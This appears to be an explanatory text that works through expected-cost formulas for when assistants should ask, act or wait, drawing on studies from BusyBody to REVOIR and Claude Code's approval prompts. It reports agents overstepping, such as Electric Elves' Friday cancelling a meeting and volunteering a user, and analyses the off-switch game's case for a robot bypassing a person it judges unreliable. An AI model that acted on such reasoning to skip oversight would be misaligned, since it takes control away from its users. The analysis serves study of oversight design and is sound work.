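Labelling hours of video takes a lot of work. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) describes a program that asked people directly whether they were busy. At random times, a small window appeared to the sound of a harp, with buttons labelled "Busy" and "Not Busy". It disappeared if the user didn't click within 60 seconds. If someone didn't answer while using the computer or talking, Horvitz and colleagues recorded them as busy. In one example, the user set the cost of an interruption at one dollar when busy and nothing when free, so a 30 per cent probability of being busy gave an expected cost of 30 cents.

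Four Microsoft employees used BusyBody for several weeks, and each produced between 470 and 2,365 training cases. The models trained on these cases classified between 70 and 87 per cent of the remaining cases correctly. These figures are hard to judge because Horvitz and colleagues don't say how often each person was busy. If someone is busy 85 per cent of the time, a program that always predicts "busy" is right 85 per cent of the time. The participants also said BusyBody's windows were "somewhat annoying", so measuring the cost of interruption this way adds to it.

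### Separate costs for wanted and unwanted services

Since a question costs different amounts in different cases, the model needs two numbers instead of one. Let c1 be the cost of asking when the user wants the service and c0 the cost when they don't. Then

expected loss of asking = p · c1 + (1 − p) · c0

Asking is better than doing nothing when this is less than p · m. Moving everything that contains p to one side gives c0 < p · (m − c1 + c0), so

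lower threshold = c0 / (m − c1 + c0)

Asking is better than acting when its expected loss is less than (1 − p) · f. This simplifies to p · c1 < (1 − p) · (f − c0), so

upper threshold = (f − c0) / (f − c0 + c1)

Both formulas apply when asking is less bad than the mistake it prevents, that is, when c1 is below m and c0 is below f. If c1 and c0 both equal c, the formulas become the earlier ones, c/m and 1 − c/f.

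To find out whether there is an ask zone at all, compare asking with guessing at p* = f / (m + f), where guessing is at its worst. The better guess has an expected loss of m · f / (m + f) there, and asking has one of (f · c1 + m · c0) / (m + f). Asking is better if f · c1 + m · c0 < m · f. Dividing by m · f gives

c1/m + c0/f < 1

If asking fails this test at p*, it fails at every value of p. This is because asking also has a higher expected loss than the better guess at p = 0 and p = 1, and the expected losses are linear between those points and p*.

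The next table uses m = 4 and c1 = 0.2 throughout:

| Situation | c0 | f | Ask zone | c1/m + c0/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 | 6 | 0.14 to 0.96 | 0.15 |
| A question disturbs the user more | 3 | 6 | 0.44 to 0.94 | 0.55 |
| A question and an unwanted calendar both disturb the user more | 3 | 9 | 0.44 to 0.97 | 0.38 |

When every question had a loss of 3, asking was never LookOut's best choice, because the loss exceeded the limit of 2.4. Here a question still has a loss of 3 for users who don't want the calendar, but only 0.2 for those who do, so LookOut should ask across about half the range of p. At p = 0.75, the expected loss of asking is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 3 = 0.9, compared with 1.5 for opening the calendar and 3 for leaving it shut.

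The home system that suspects a gas leak is the opposite case, because asking does more harm when there is a leak than when there isn't. It should close the valve without asking when the probability of a leak is above about 0.12. Under the new formula for the lower threshold, it should start asking at about 0.01.

### What deep focus does to the ask zone

With a single cost of asking, the ask zone shrank from both ends as the user got busier, but with two costs most of the change is at the lower end. In the table, raising c0 from 0.6 to 3 moves the lower threshold from 0.14 to 0.44 but the upper threshold only from 0.96 to 0.94.

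Even that small fall in the upper threshold disappears once the model includes the fact that an unwanted calendar also interrupts an absorbed user. The upper threshold depends on c1 and on the difference between f and c0. If deep focus adds 2.4 to both f and c0, the difference is unchanged and the threshold stays at 0.96. If f rises from 6 to 9, as in the last row, the threshold rises to 0.97. The busy user's ask zone is still narrower, but only because its lower threshold has risen.

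In *AI as Design Material*, a university lecture based partly on Horvitz's paper, Mutlu teaches that a program should wait more often when the user is deeply focused. The formulas support this for messages with p between 0.14 and 0.44. When the user is absorbed, LookOut should stop asking about these messages and leave the calendar shut. It should still ask about nearly all the other messages it normally asks about, and it shouldn't start opening the calendar at lower probabilities to spare the user a question.

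### Signs of focus that are also signs of need

Programmers need both help and long stretches of concentration, so this problem comes up constantly with AI programming assistants. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes an assistant that holds back its suggestions when the programmer types fast, makes many corrections or has many errors. It treats these as signs that the programmer doesn't want to be interrupted.

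Errors and corrections can also mean that the programmer is stuck, which raises p. Suppose m = 4, f = 6 and c1 = 0.2 throughout, and that p = 0.4 and c0 = 0.6 before the errors start. At that point the assistant should ask. If the errors only mean that the programmer is concentrating, c0 rises to 3 and p stays at 0.4, which is below the new lower threshold of 0.44, so the assistant should do nothing. But if the errors also raise p to 0.7, the assistant should still ask, because asking has an expected loss of 1.04, compared with 1.8 for acting and 2.8 for doing nothing. A filter based only on how busy the programmer seems would suppress this offer, even though the programmer is now more likely to want help.

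Silence is just as ambiguous, because a programmer who isn't typing may be thinking. Codellaborator, the experimental assistant in *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), therefore waits for 30 seconds of inactivity before offering help. If the programmer ignores the offer and stays idle, the assistant adds another 30 seconds to the wait. It also looks for natural breaks, such as when the programmer finishes a block of code, runs the program or pastes in several lines. This follows the same idea as Adamczyk and Bailey's best moments, but the software has to recognise the break without an experimenter watching the screen.

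Adding 30 seconds to the wait after each ignored offer is a simple way to learn from the user, but it treats two different explanations the same way. The programmer may have ignored the offer because they didn't need help, which is evidence about p, or because they were too absorbed to look at it, which is evidence about c0. Waiting longer makes sense in either case, but if the programmer didn't need help, the assistant should also improve its guesses about who does, and a longer wait won't do that.

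### When the estimated cost is wrong

Any of these measurements can be far off for a particular user. Suppose again that there is a single cost c, with m = 4 and f = 6, and that LookOut assumes c is 0.6 when it is really 1.8. LookOut then asks at probabilities from 0.15 to 0.90, when it should ask only from 0.45 to 0.70.

| p | Best option | Expected loss of the best option | Loss from asking | Unnecessary loss |
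|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Do nothing | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.30 | Do nothing | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | Ask | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.80 | Act | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.85 | Act | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Over 100 messages with probabilities spread evenly from zero to one, LookOut would lose about 142 if it underestimated the burden of asking the user, and 112 if it estimated that burden correctly. A version that could only guess would lose 120, so the underestimate makes LookOut worse than a program that can't ask.

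Overestimating c is safer than underestimating it. If LookOut assumes c is 1.8 when it is really 0.6, it loses about 82 instead of 52. That is again 30 more than necessary, but still much less than it would lose by guessing. A program that overestimates c asks only when a question really is the best option, though not every time it is, so its questions never make things worse on average. A designer who is unsure about c should therefore err on the high side.

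Small errors hardly matter. With evenly spread probabilities, and as long as the true and estimated costs are both below the limit of 2.4, the average unnecessary loss per message is

½ · (error in c)² · (1/m + 1/f)

An error of 1.2 loses 0.30 per message, an error of 0.6 loses 0.075, and an error of 0.3 loses about 0.02. A good classifier would reduce the loss further, because the two estimates would lead to different decisions on fewer messages.

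The same formula shows what it is worth to detect whether the user is busy. Suppose c is 0.6 when the user is free and 1.8 when they are busy, and each is true half the time. A program that always uses the average, 1.2, is off by 0.6 every time and loses an unnecessary 7.5 over 100 messages. The table compares this with two detectors that are as accurate as the BusyBody models for the participants with the lowest and highest scores, assuming that they are right equally often in both states:

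| Accuracy of the detector | Unnecessary loss if the program treats it as certain | Unnecessary loss if the program uses the expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| 87 per cent | 3.9 | 3.4 |

A program that assumes the weaker detector is always right does worse than one that ignores it, because 30 times in 100 it uses a cost that is off by 1.2. The expected-cost formula avoids this by giving a cost of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.96 when the detector reports that the user is free, and 1.44 when it reports that the user is busy. With these costs, the detector saves 1.2 over 100 messages, as much as asking a free user two fewer questions.

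## Answers that are wrong, missing or careless

A busy user loses more from a question and may also click the wrong button, ignore the question, or say yes without reading it. The thresholds so far assume that the user always answers correctly. A less reliable answer is worth less, so asking is the best option in fewer cases.

### Wrong answers

Suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not they want the service, and the program follows the answer. Asking then loses c every time, plus the cost of a miss or of an unwanted action whenever the answer is wrong:

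expected loss of asking = c + e · p · m + e · (1 − p) · f

Asking is better than doing nothing when this is less than p · m. Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives c + e · f < p · ((1 − e) · m + e · f), so

lower threshold = (c + e · f) / ((1 − e) · m + e · f)

Asking is better than acting when its expected loss is less than (1 − p) · f. This simplifies to p · ((1 − e) · f + e · m) < (1 − e) · f − c, so

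upper threshold = ((1 − e) · f − c) / ((1 − e) · f + e · m)

With m = 4, f = 6 and c = 0.6, even a modest error rate narrows the ask zone a good deal:

| Error rate, e | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Width of the ask zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

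To find where the zone closes, compare asking with guessing at p*, where either guess has an expected loss of m · f / (m + f). Asking is better there only if

c < (1 − 2e) · m · f / (m + f)

With c = 0.6, asking is never the best option once the error rate reaches 37.5 per cent, even though the user is still right more than half the time. At 50 per cent, the answer is no better than a coin toss, so asking isn't worthwhile if it has any downside.

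The formulas also show when a program shouldn't ask because it couldn't sensibly use the reply. Suppose p = 0.95 and one answer in ten is wrong. If the user says no, the probability that they want the calendar is still 0.68, above the 0.6 threshold for opening it. LookOut would have to either ignore the answer or follow one that is probably wrong.

### Questions that nobody answers

Some users never reply. Suppose half of all questions go unanswered, every reply is correct, and LookOut leaves the calendar shut if it hears nothing. With r for the probability of a reply, asking has an expected loss of c + (1 − r) · p · m, which gives

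lower threshold = c / (r · m) = 0.6 / 2 = 0.30

upper threshold = (f − c) / (f + (1 − r) · m) = 5.4 / 8 = 0.675

The range of probabilities in which LookOut should ask shrinks from 0.15–0.90 to 0.30–0.675. The upper threshold moves more than the lower one because LookOut does nothing if the user doesn't answer, which is a poor choice when the user probably wants the calendar. At p = 0.75, asking has an expected loss of 0.6 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.1, while opening the calendar without asking has an expected loss of 1.5, so LookOut should open it.

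A better default recovers part of the zone. If LookOut opens the calendar after silence whenever p is above 0.6, asking at p = 0.75 has an expected loss of 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.35, less than either guess. The zone then runs from 0.30 to 0.80, as if every user replied but each question added a loss of 1.2 instead of 0.6. In general, with the best default, a reply rate of r has the same effect as dividing c by r.

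This assumes that silence tells us nothing about what the user wants, which is often untrue. If 70 per cent of users who want the calendar reply, but only 30 per cent of those who don't, silence lowers p from 0.75 to 0.56. LookOut should then leave the calendar closed after all. Where an action needs the user's permission, silence doesn't count as permission, so the default has to be inaction whatever p is.

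### When colleagues are waiting for the reply

An unanswered offer to open a calendar harms only the user, but in a team, other people may be unable to continue until the reply arrives. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system that gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software agent called Friday. Friday could delay or cancel its user's meetings, volunteer the user for presentations and order lunch.

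The first version of Friday learned from users' past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. Scerri and colleagues then gave the user five minutes to reply, after which Friday decided by itself. One user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. The time limit prevented indefinite waits, but Friday then made decisions it had referred to the user because it wasn't fit to make them.

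Scerri and colleagues' solution was to plan, before asking, what to do if no reply came. A transfer-of-control strategy is a sequence of steps that pass a decision to someone, take it back, or allow more time for it. For example, Friday might ask the user, delay the meeting by 15 minutes if there is no reply, ask again, and only then decide. To compare such sequences, they combined four estimates: how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply was at each moment, how much the team lost by waiting, and the benefits and drawbacks of a delay. They put the average reply time at five minutes for a user at a workstation and an hour for one with a handheld device.

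They calculated these expected utilities for three situations:

| Situation | Decide alone | Ask and wait for ever | Ask, then decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 |

The huge losses arise because the penalty for waiting grows exponentially in the model, so the ranking is more informative than the sizes. Asking first is clearly better than deciding alone for small meetings, but no better for a large meeting when the user is absent.

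A program should stop waiting when the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's decision over its own. At p = 0.75, LookOut's better guess has an expected loss of 1.5, which a correct reply would avoid. If replies take five minutes on average, and the chance of one arriving in the next minute is the same however long LookOut has waited, another minute of waiting gains about 1.5/5 = 0.3. LookOut should stop waiting once a minute loses more than that. If replies take an hour on average, the limit is 0.025.

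A program may be right to wait indefinitely if each minute of delay does no more harm than the last and the chance of a reply never falls, because it faces the same choice after every minute of silence. In practice, the chance of a reply does fall, since a long silence suggests that the user has gone home.

About ten people used Electric Elves between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that after they introduced the new method, Friday never repeated its earlier serious mistakes. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. The study had no comparison group, and the model did not allow for wrong replies.

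### Replies that the program mishears

A program can also misinterpret a user's correct answer. LookOut accepted spoken replies in its hands-free mode, but a speech recogniser in a noisy room may miss a "yeah" or pick up the user's conversation with someone else. Horvitz and Paek built DeepListener to deal with this problem and first tried it on LookOut's offers.

DeepListener estimated a probability for each possible meaning of the sound, such as yes, no, a request for more time, or speech that wasn't meant for the computer, instead of relying only on the recogniser's best guess. It then chose the response with the highest expected utility, which could be to perform the service, ask the user to repeat the reply, apologise and withdraw, or explain what it had understood so far.

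In one session, DeepListener offered to schedule a meeting while people were talking in the background. It inferred that it had probably overheard them, and displayed a thought bubble above its animated character to ask whether the words were meant for it. The user gave a muffled yes. "Yes" was now the most likely meaning, but asking for a repeat still had a higher expected utility than performing the service, so DeepListener asked. When the user said "sure", it went ahead.

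Paek and Horvitz's *On the Utility of Decision-Theoretic Hidden Subdialog* contrasts DeepListener with a common rule of asking again whenever the recogniser's confidence is below a fixed level. A system with such a rule treats each reply as if it were the first, so it may recognise "yes" twice with the same low confidence and still ask a third time. DeepListener carried its probabilities over between turns, so two doubtful replies could together give a fairly certain answer.

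In the example of accepting invitations in the user's name, m = 4 and f = 96. If c = 0.6 and the recogniser confuses yes and no 20 per cent of the time, the formulas for wrong answers give an ask zone from 0.88 to 0.98. At p = 0.90, LookOut asks and hears "yes", which raises p to 0.973. This is still below 0.98, so it asks again. A second "yes" raises p to 0.993, and it accepts. If LookOut reset p to 0.90 before each question, every "yes" would raise p only to 0.973, and it would keep asking until the user gave up or a separate limit stopped it.

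The calculation treats the two recognition errors as independent. This is reasonable for brief noise, but steady noise may distort both replies in the same way. The problem is worse with careless users. Someone who clicks "yes" out of habit will probably click it again when an "Are you sure?" prompt appears, so the second answer adds almost no information.

DeepListener also took account of the stakes. Paek and Horvitz compare mishearing a reply to "Would you like to view the next email message?" with mishearing one to "Would you like a clean install?" of an operating system. The first mistake is easy to correct and the second is almost irreversible, so the system should seek more confirmation before acting on the second reply. They illustrate the method with sample sessions but don't report how often DeepListener identified the user's intention correctly.

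### The off-switch game

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, a robot can act, switch itself off or let a person decide, and its decision takes into account how reliable the person is. Let U be the action's utility for the person, where switching off has a utility of zero. The robot doesn't know U, but it assigns a probability to each possible value.

If the person is rational, they allow the action when U is positive and switch the robot off when U is negative. Deferring therefore gives the better result for every value of U. A robot that decides by itself has to choose one option for all of them, so if asking is free,

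average of the larger of U and 0 ≥ the larger of (average U) and 0

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same reasoning explains why free information is harmless on average. It works only because the person's choice depends on U. If the robot were just as likely to be switched off when its action was good as when it was bad, for example by lightning, deferring would never be better than the robot's own best choice.

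An error-prone person lies between these two cases. For the calendar, with an error rate of 10 per cent and no penalty for asking, the formulas for wrong answers give an ask zone from 0.14 to 0.93. Outside that zone, the robot still does better to decide alone. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the thresholds are the error rate e and 1 − e, so the robot should defer only when the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If each question also carries a penalty of 0.6, the calendar's ask zone is again 0.29 to 0.83.

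A robot that is certain of its action's value to a person should expect a worse result from deferring to that person if they might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows that it should drive there safely, and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing so, so putting an off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible.

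For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive a general formula:

gain from deferring = σ² · S − |μ| · P(correction)

S is the average increase in the probability that the person allows the action as U rises by one unit. P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules what the robot would have done. The first term is the benefit of getting corrections from someone who responds to U, and the second is the loss there would be if corrections came at random. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, so a person who responds only weakly to U can still be worth consulting if the robot is uncertain enough.

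A designer might try to exploit this by making the robot less certain than its evidence justifies. The robot then defers more, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that it also produces less value on average, with a sharper drop when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes how a robot that is too uncertain has a strong incentive to defer but is too inefficient to be useful.

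In the game, the robot has a reason to bypass the person if it estimates that their judgement is poor. For a calendar window, this only means skipping a question. But when software can delete files, its designer should make permission a fixed requirement, so that a low estimate of the user's judgement can't remove it.

Their model of human error also makes an optimistic assumption. The person makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake, and the probability of allowing the action is

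P(allow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 2, the person allows an action with U = −1 about 38 per cent of the time, one with U = −6 about 5 per cent of the time, and one with U = −20 about once in 22,000 times. This may suit a person who reads each request and weighs it. It doesn't suit someone who has stopped reading.

### Prompts that people approve without reading

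Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer, can ask for approval constantly. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the share accepted at 97 per cent.

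A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 per cent of the commands are harmless and useful, a user who checks each one and makes no mistakes will approve 97 per cent of them. To find out whether users are reading the commands, researchers have to include some that users should reject.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

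The off-switch model predicts the opposite of these results. A clearly dangerous command has a very negative U, so a noisily rational person should almost always reject it, but 86 per cent of the testers approved it. Approval from such a person is weak evidence that a command is safe. If one command in 100 is dangerous and users approve 97 per cent of the safe ones, approval lowers the probability of danger only from 1 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

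The study may overstate the problem. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. Anthropic also ran the study to support a change to its own product, which replaces most approval prompts with an automatic check. And Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so the decline from 17 to 5 per cent may partly reflect differences between short and long sessions. Even so, the testers missed so many dangerous commands early on that fatigue can't be the only cause.

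Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This may be because plans contain more to object to. But plans are also less frequent than commands and easier to relate to what the user wanted, which suggests that a few questions about the overall approach would get better answers than many about single steps.

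Careless approval changes the thresholds differently from random error, because all the mistakes are in one direction. Let d be the share of unwanted actions that the user rejects, and suppose that they never reject a wanted one. Then

lower threshold = (c + (1 − d) · f) / (m + (1 − d) · f)

upper threshold = 1 − c / (d · f)

If users catch half of the unwanted actions, LookOut's ask zone is 0.51 to 0.80. If they catch only 13.6 per cent, as the testers did, there is no ask zone, because asking would be worthwhile only if its penalty were below 0.33. LookOut should then go back to the single threshold of 0.6, and act only above it. A program whose users have stopped reading therefore still can't act freely. At p = 0.55, LookOut should do nothing, whereas it would ask if its users were attentive.

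### How each question can weaken the next

If the prompts caused the decline during the testers' sessions, asking has a drawback that c doesn't include. Each question would make the user slightly less likely to notice the next problem, so a program could ask too much even when every question seems worthwhile by itself.

Suppose an unwanted command does as much harm as 1,000 questions, and that users catch 17 per cent of such commands during the first 50 prompts and 5 per cent after that. With a fresh user, a question is worth asking if the probability of harm is above 1/170, or about 0.6 per cent. With a tired one, the probability has to be above 2 per cent. A coding agent now has to run 100 commands. Ten of them have a 3 per cent chance of being harmful and the other 90 have a 0.7 per cent chance, with the riskier ones spread evenly through the session. The table shows what three policies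 gain compared with never asking:

| Policy | Questions | Gain, measured in questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every command | 100 | 2 |
| Ask whenever the next question is worth its own cost | 55 | 32 |
| Ask about the 10 riskier commands and 40 others | 50 | 49 |

The second policy uses the correct detection rate for every question but still wastes the user's attention. The agent asks about all of the first 50 commands, so the user is already tired when it reaches half of the risky ones. Under the third policy, the agent asks only five fewer questions and gains 50% more, but it has to predict how many risky commands are still to come. A calculation that considers one question at a time leaves out that prediction.

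Users can also respond to too many questions by switching them off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off altogether.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits among users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python". Such a rule removes the questions that matter along with the harmless ones, so the program may never ask again.

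Some of this is trust rather than fatigue. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study by Anthropic, which found that new users of Claude Code let it work without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions and that experienced users give it more freedom. People who have watched a program make good decisions have reason to check it less. Unlike fatigue, which depends on how often the program has asked, this trust should depend on how it has performed.

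Both companies now use a second model to screen requests before they reach the user. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex, of which 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The second model approved 713 and rejected seven. After the rejections, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

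Cutting 720 questions to three should leave the user with more attention for each one, though Trębacz and colleagues don't report whether users read them more carefully. In Anthropic's study, the screening model blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands but missed 116, and the human testers caught only six of those. A person who approves by habit is therefore a weak backup, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

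## Correcting, waiting and searching instead of asking

Besides guessing or asking, a program that is unsure what its user wants can act and let the user correct the result, offer a smaller service, postpone the question, or look for the answer itself. Each of these options adds a line to Horvitz's graph, and asking is best only where its line is still the highest.

### Acting first and correcting afterwards

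In the running example, an unwanted calendar loses 6. If the user can undo it, the loss is usually smaller. Let s be the share of unwanted actions that the user notices in time, and k the loss from undoing one of them. The average loss from an unwanted action is then

f after corrections = s · k + (1 − s) · f

Suppose the user notices 95 per cent of unwanted calendars and loses 1 by undoing each. The average loss from an unwanted calendar falls from 6 to 0.95 + 0.30 = 1.25. If the user still loses 0.6 by being asked, the upper threshold falls from 0.90 to 1 − 0.6/1.25 = 0.52. The lower threshold stays at 0.15, because correcting unwanted actions doesn't change m.

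Corrections have this effect because the user has to answer every question but only has to correct the wrong guesses. Over 100 messages with p = 0.75, asking every time loses 60, while opening the calendar every time and letting the user close the 25 unwanted ones loses about 31.

| Share of mistakes noticed | Loss from undoing one | Average loss from an unwanted action | Ask zone |
|---|---|---|---|
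| 0% | – | 6 | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| 50% | 1 | 3.5 | 0.15 to 0.83 |
| 80% | 1 | 2 | 0.15 to 0.70 |
| 95% | 1 | 1.25 | 0.15 to 0.52 |
| 95% | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.15 to 0.38 |
| 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 | None |

In the last row, the upper threshold would be 0.14, which is below the lower one, so LookOut should never ask. It should open the calendar when p is above 0.7/4.7, or about 0.15. With m = 4 and c = 0.6, the ask zone disappears whenever the average loss from an unwanted action is less than about 0.71.

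Unnoticed mistakes matter more as the stakes rise. If LookOut accepts invitations and an unwanted acceptance loses 96, the 5 per cent of mistakes that the user overlooks add 4.8 to the average loss per mistake. The upper threshold is then 0.90, even though undoing a noticed mistake loses only 1. A program that relies on corrections therefore has to show the user what it assumed. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, most agents often acted without mentioning their doubts, which suggests that language models can't be trusted to do this unprompted.

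Users also have to check the program's work for mistakes, even when there are none. If checking loses 0.2 per action, acting at p = 0.6 loses 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.7, so asking is better again. The upper threshold rises from 0.52 to 0.68.

Users can also correct a miss by calling up the service themselves. If one click on LookOut's icon reduces the loss from a miss to 1, and showing an unwanted calendar loses 1.25, then a question that loses 0.6 is never worth asking. None of this applies to actions that need permission, because letting users object afterwards does not count as getting their permission.

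### Comparing a question with a correction

A correction can also tell the program what the user wanted, so that it can try again. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this into a language-model assistant called REVOIR. Like Dong and colleagues' agent, it imagines the replies to each candidate question and estimates how much they would improve its next action. It also imagines the corrections it would receive if it acted at once:

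value of acting = value of the first attempt + P(correction) × (value of the second attempt − cost of the correction)

value of asking = value of acting after the reply − cost of the question and the reply

REVOIR asks only if asking has the higher value. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the assistant's best guess has a 70 per cent chance of being right. A question and a correction each reveal what the user meant and subtract 0.1 from the value. If the assistant gets only one attempt, guessing is worth 0.7 on average and asking is worth 0.9, so it should ask. If the user can correct a wrong guess, guessing is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so it should guess.

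Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of questions with more than one reasonable reading. For example, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" could refer to the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. REVOIR kept a list of five possible readings, considered five clarifying questions at a time, and asked at most ten in a conversation. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, played a user who had one reading in mind and scored the final answer from 0 to 1. In one version of the test, the conversation ended after the first answer. In the other, the simulated user could reject an answer and explain what they had meant, up to five times.

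Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with several alternatives. One chose questions by how much uncertainty they would remove, less their cost. Another kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a fixed level. A third, known as ReAct, let the language model reason in words and decide for itself. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on 380 test cases:

| Method | Questions, one attempt | Score | Questions + corrections | Score |
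|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, tightest word limit | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, looser word limit | 5.18 | 0.550 | 2.40 + 1.23 | 0.569 |
| Removing uncertainty, less cost | 5.32 | 0.540 | 5.66 + 1.25 | 0.577 |
| Fixed uncertainty level | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 + 1.95 | 0.541 |
| Model decides for itself | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.568 |

When users could correct it, REVOIR asked fewer questions under all seven word limits that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried. Most of the other methods asked more, although the one that removes uncertainty asked slightly fewer under its four loosest limits. REVOIR's total of questions and corrections was lower under six of the limits, but rose from 1.94 to 2.24 under the tightest.

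The scores differ little. The model scored 0.495 when it answered the question directly and 0.619 when it had already seen the right answer, so there was little room to improve. REVOIR's main advantage was reaching similar scores with fewer interruptions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each question or correction and found that REVOIR did best once the penalty was above 0.008 with one attempt, or 0.002 with corrections. With one attempt, however, their scores imply that answering at once beats every tested version of REVOIR when the penalty per question is above about 0.022.

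REVOIR also penalizes messages rather lightly. Under the tightest limit, there is no penalty for messages of up to 100 words from the assistant or 50 from the user, and beyond that the penalty rises with length. A short question therefore carries no penalty, however badly it interrupts the user. REVOIR also assumes that the chance of a correction is one minus the probability of the most likely reading, whatever the answer, although an answer that covers two readings should need fewer corrections.

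### More reasoning and fewer questions

Several recent models let a developer choose how much they reason before they reply, but in tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, more reasoning did little to help models notice that a request was ambiguous. The researchers tried five levels of effort with GPT-5.4-mini in the set-up where the model decides for itself. Above the "low" level, it asked for very little clarification, and its scores improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed a similar pattern.

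Asking less can be reasonable, since a model may work out the likely meaning by thinking harder. But reasoning can't reveal which film a particular user had in mind, and these models scored lower than REVOIR when they had only one attempt. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models spend their extra effort on writing a better answer, without considering whether a question would help.

The second test, ADAPT, used household cooking tasks such as preparing an omelette in a text simulation with more than 230 objects. Each simulated user had hidden preferences, for example for non-dairy milk or for having drinks served first. The score is the percentage of these preferences that the finished meal satisfied. There were no corrections in this test, and each question cost only 0.0005. The results below are for Llama-3.1-70B with users whose preferences had not appeared in any training data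 or examples:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| Model decides for itself | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Model told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR nearly matched the policy of always asking while asking about a tenth as many questions. Much of this came from how it represented its beliefs, since calculating the value of a question helps only if the probabilities used are reasonable. The version in the table estimates the probability of each preference separately. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had it compare complete sets of preferences instead, without examples, it satisfied only 33.0 per cent of preferences, less than a model that decided for itself.

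### Simulated users who always check

Both tests relied on simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read finished conversations from the question-answering task and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. These readers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, including 64 of the 71 where it accepted the answer but only 8 of the 18 where it rejected the answer. They were more lenient than the simulated user, partly because some accepted answers that conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant.

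A lenient user makes fewer corrections, which favours acting, but may also end up with the wrong answer. In the formula for corrections, the simulated user has an s close to 1, because it checks every answer against the intended meaning. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did simulate inattentive users, who dismissed a fifth of the requests for clarification with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's results held up well, but this tests careless replies to questions, not unnoticed mistakes. The experiment shows that an assistant can adapt to reliable corrections, but not how often real users would provide them.

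### Doing less when the program is unsure

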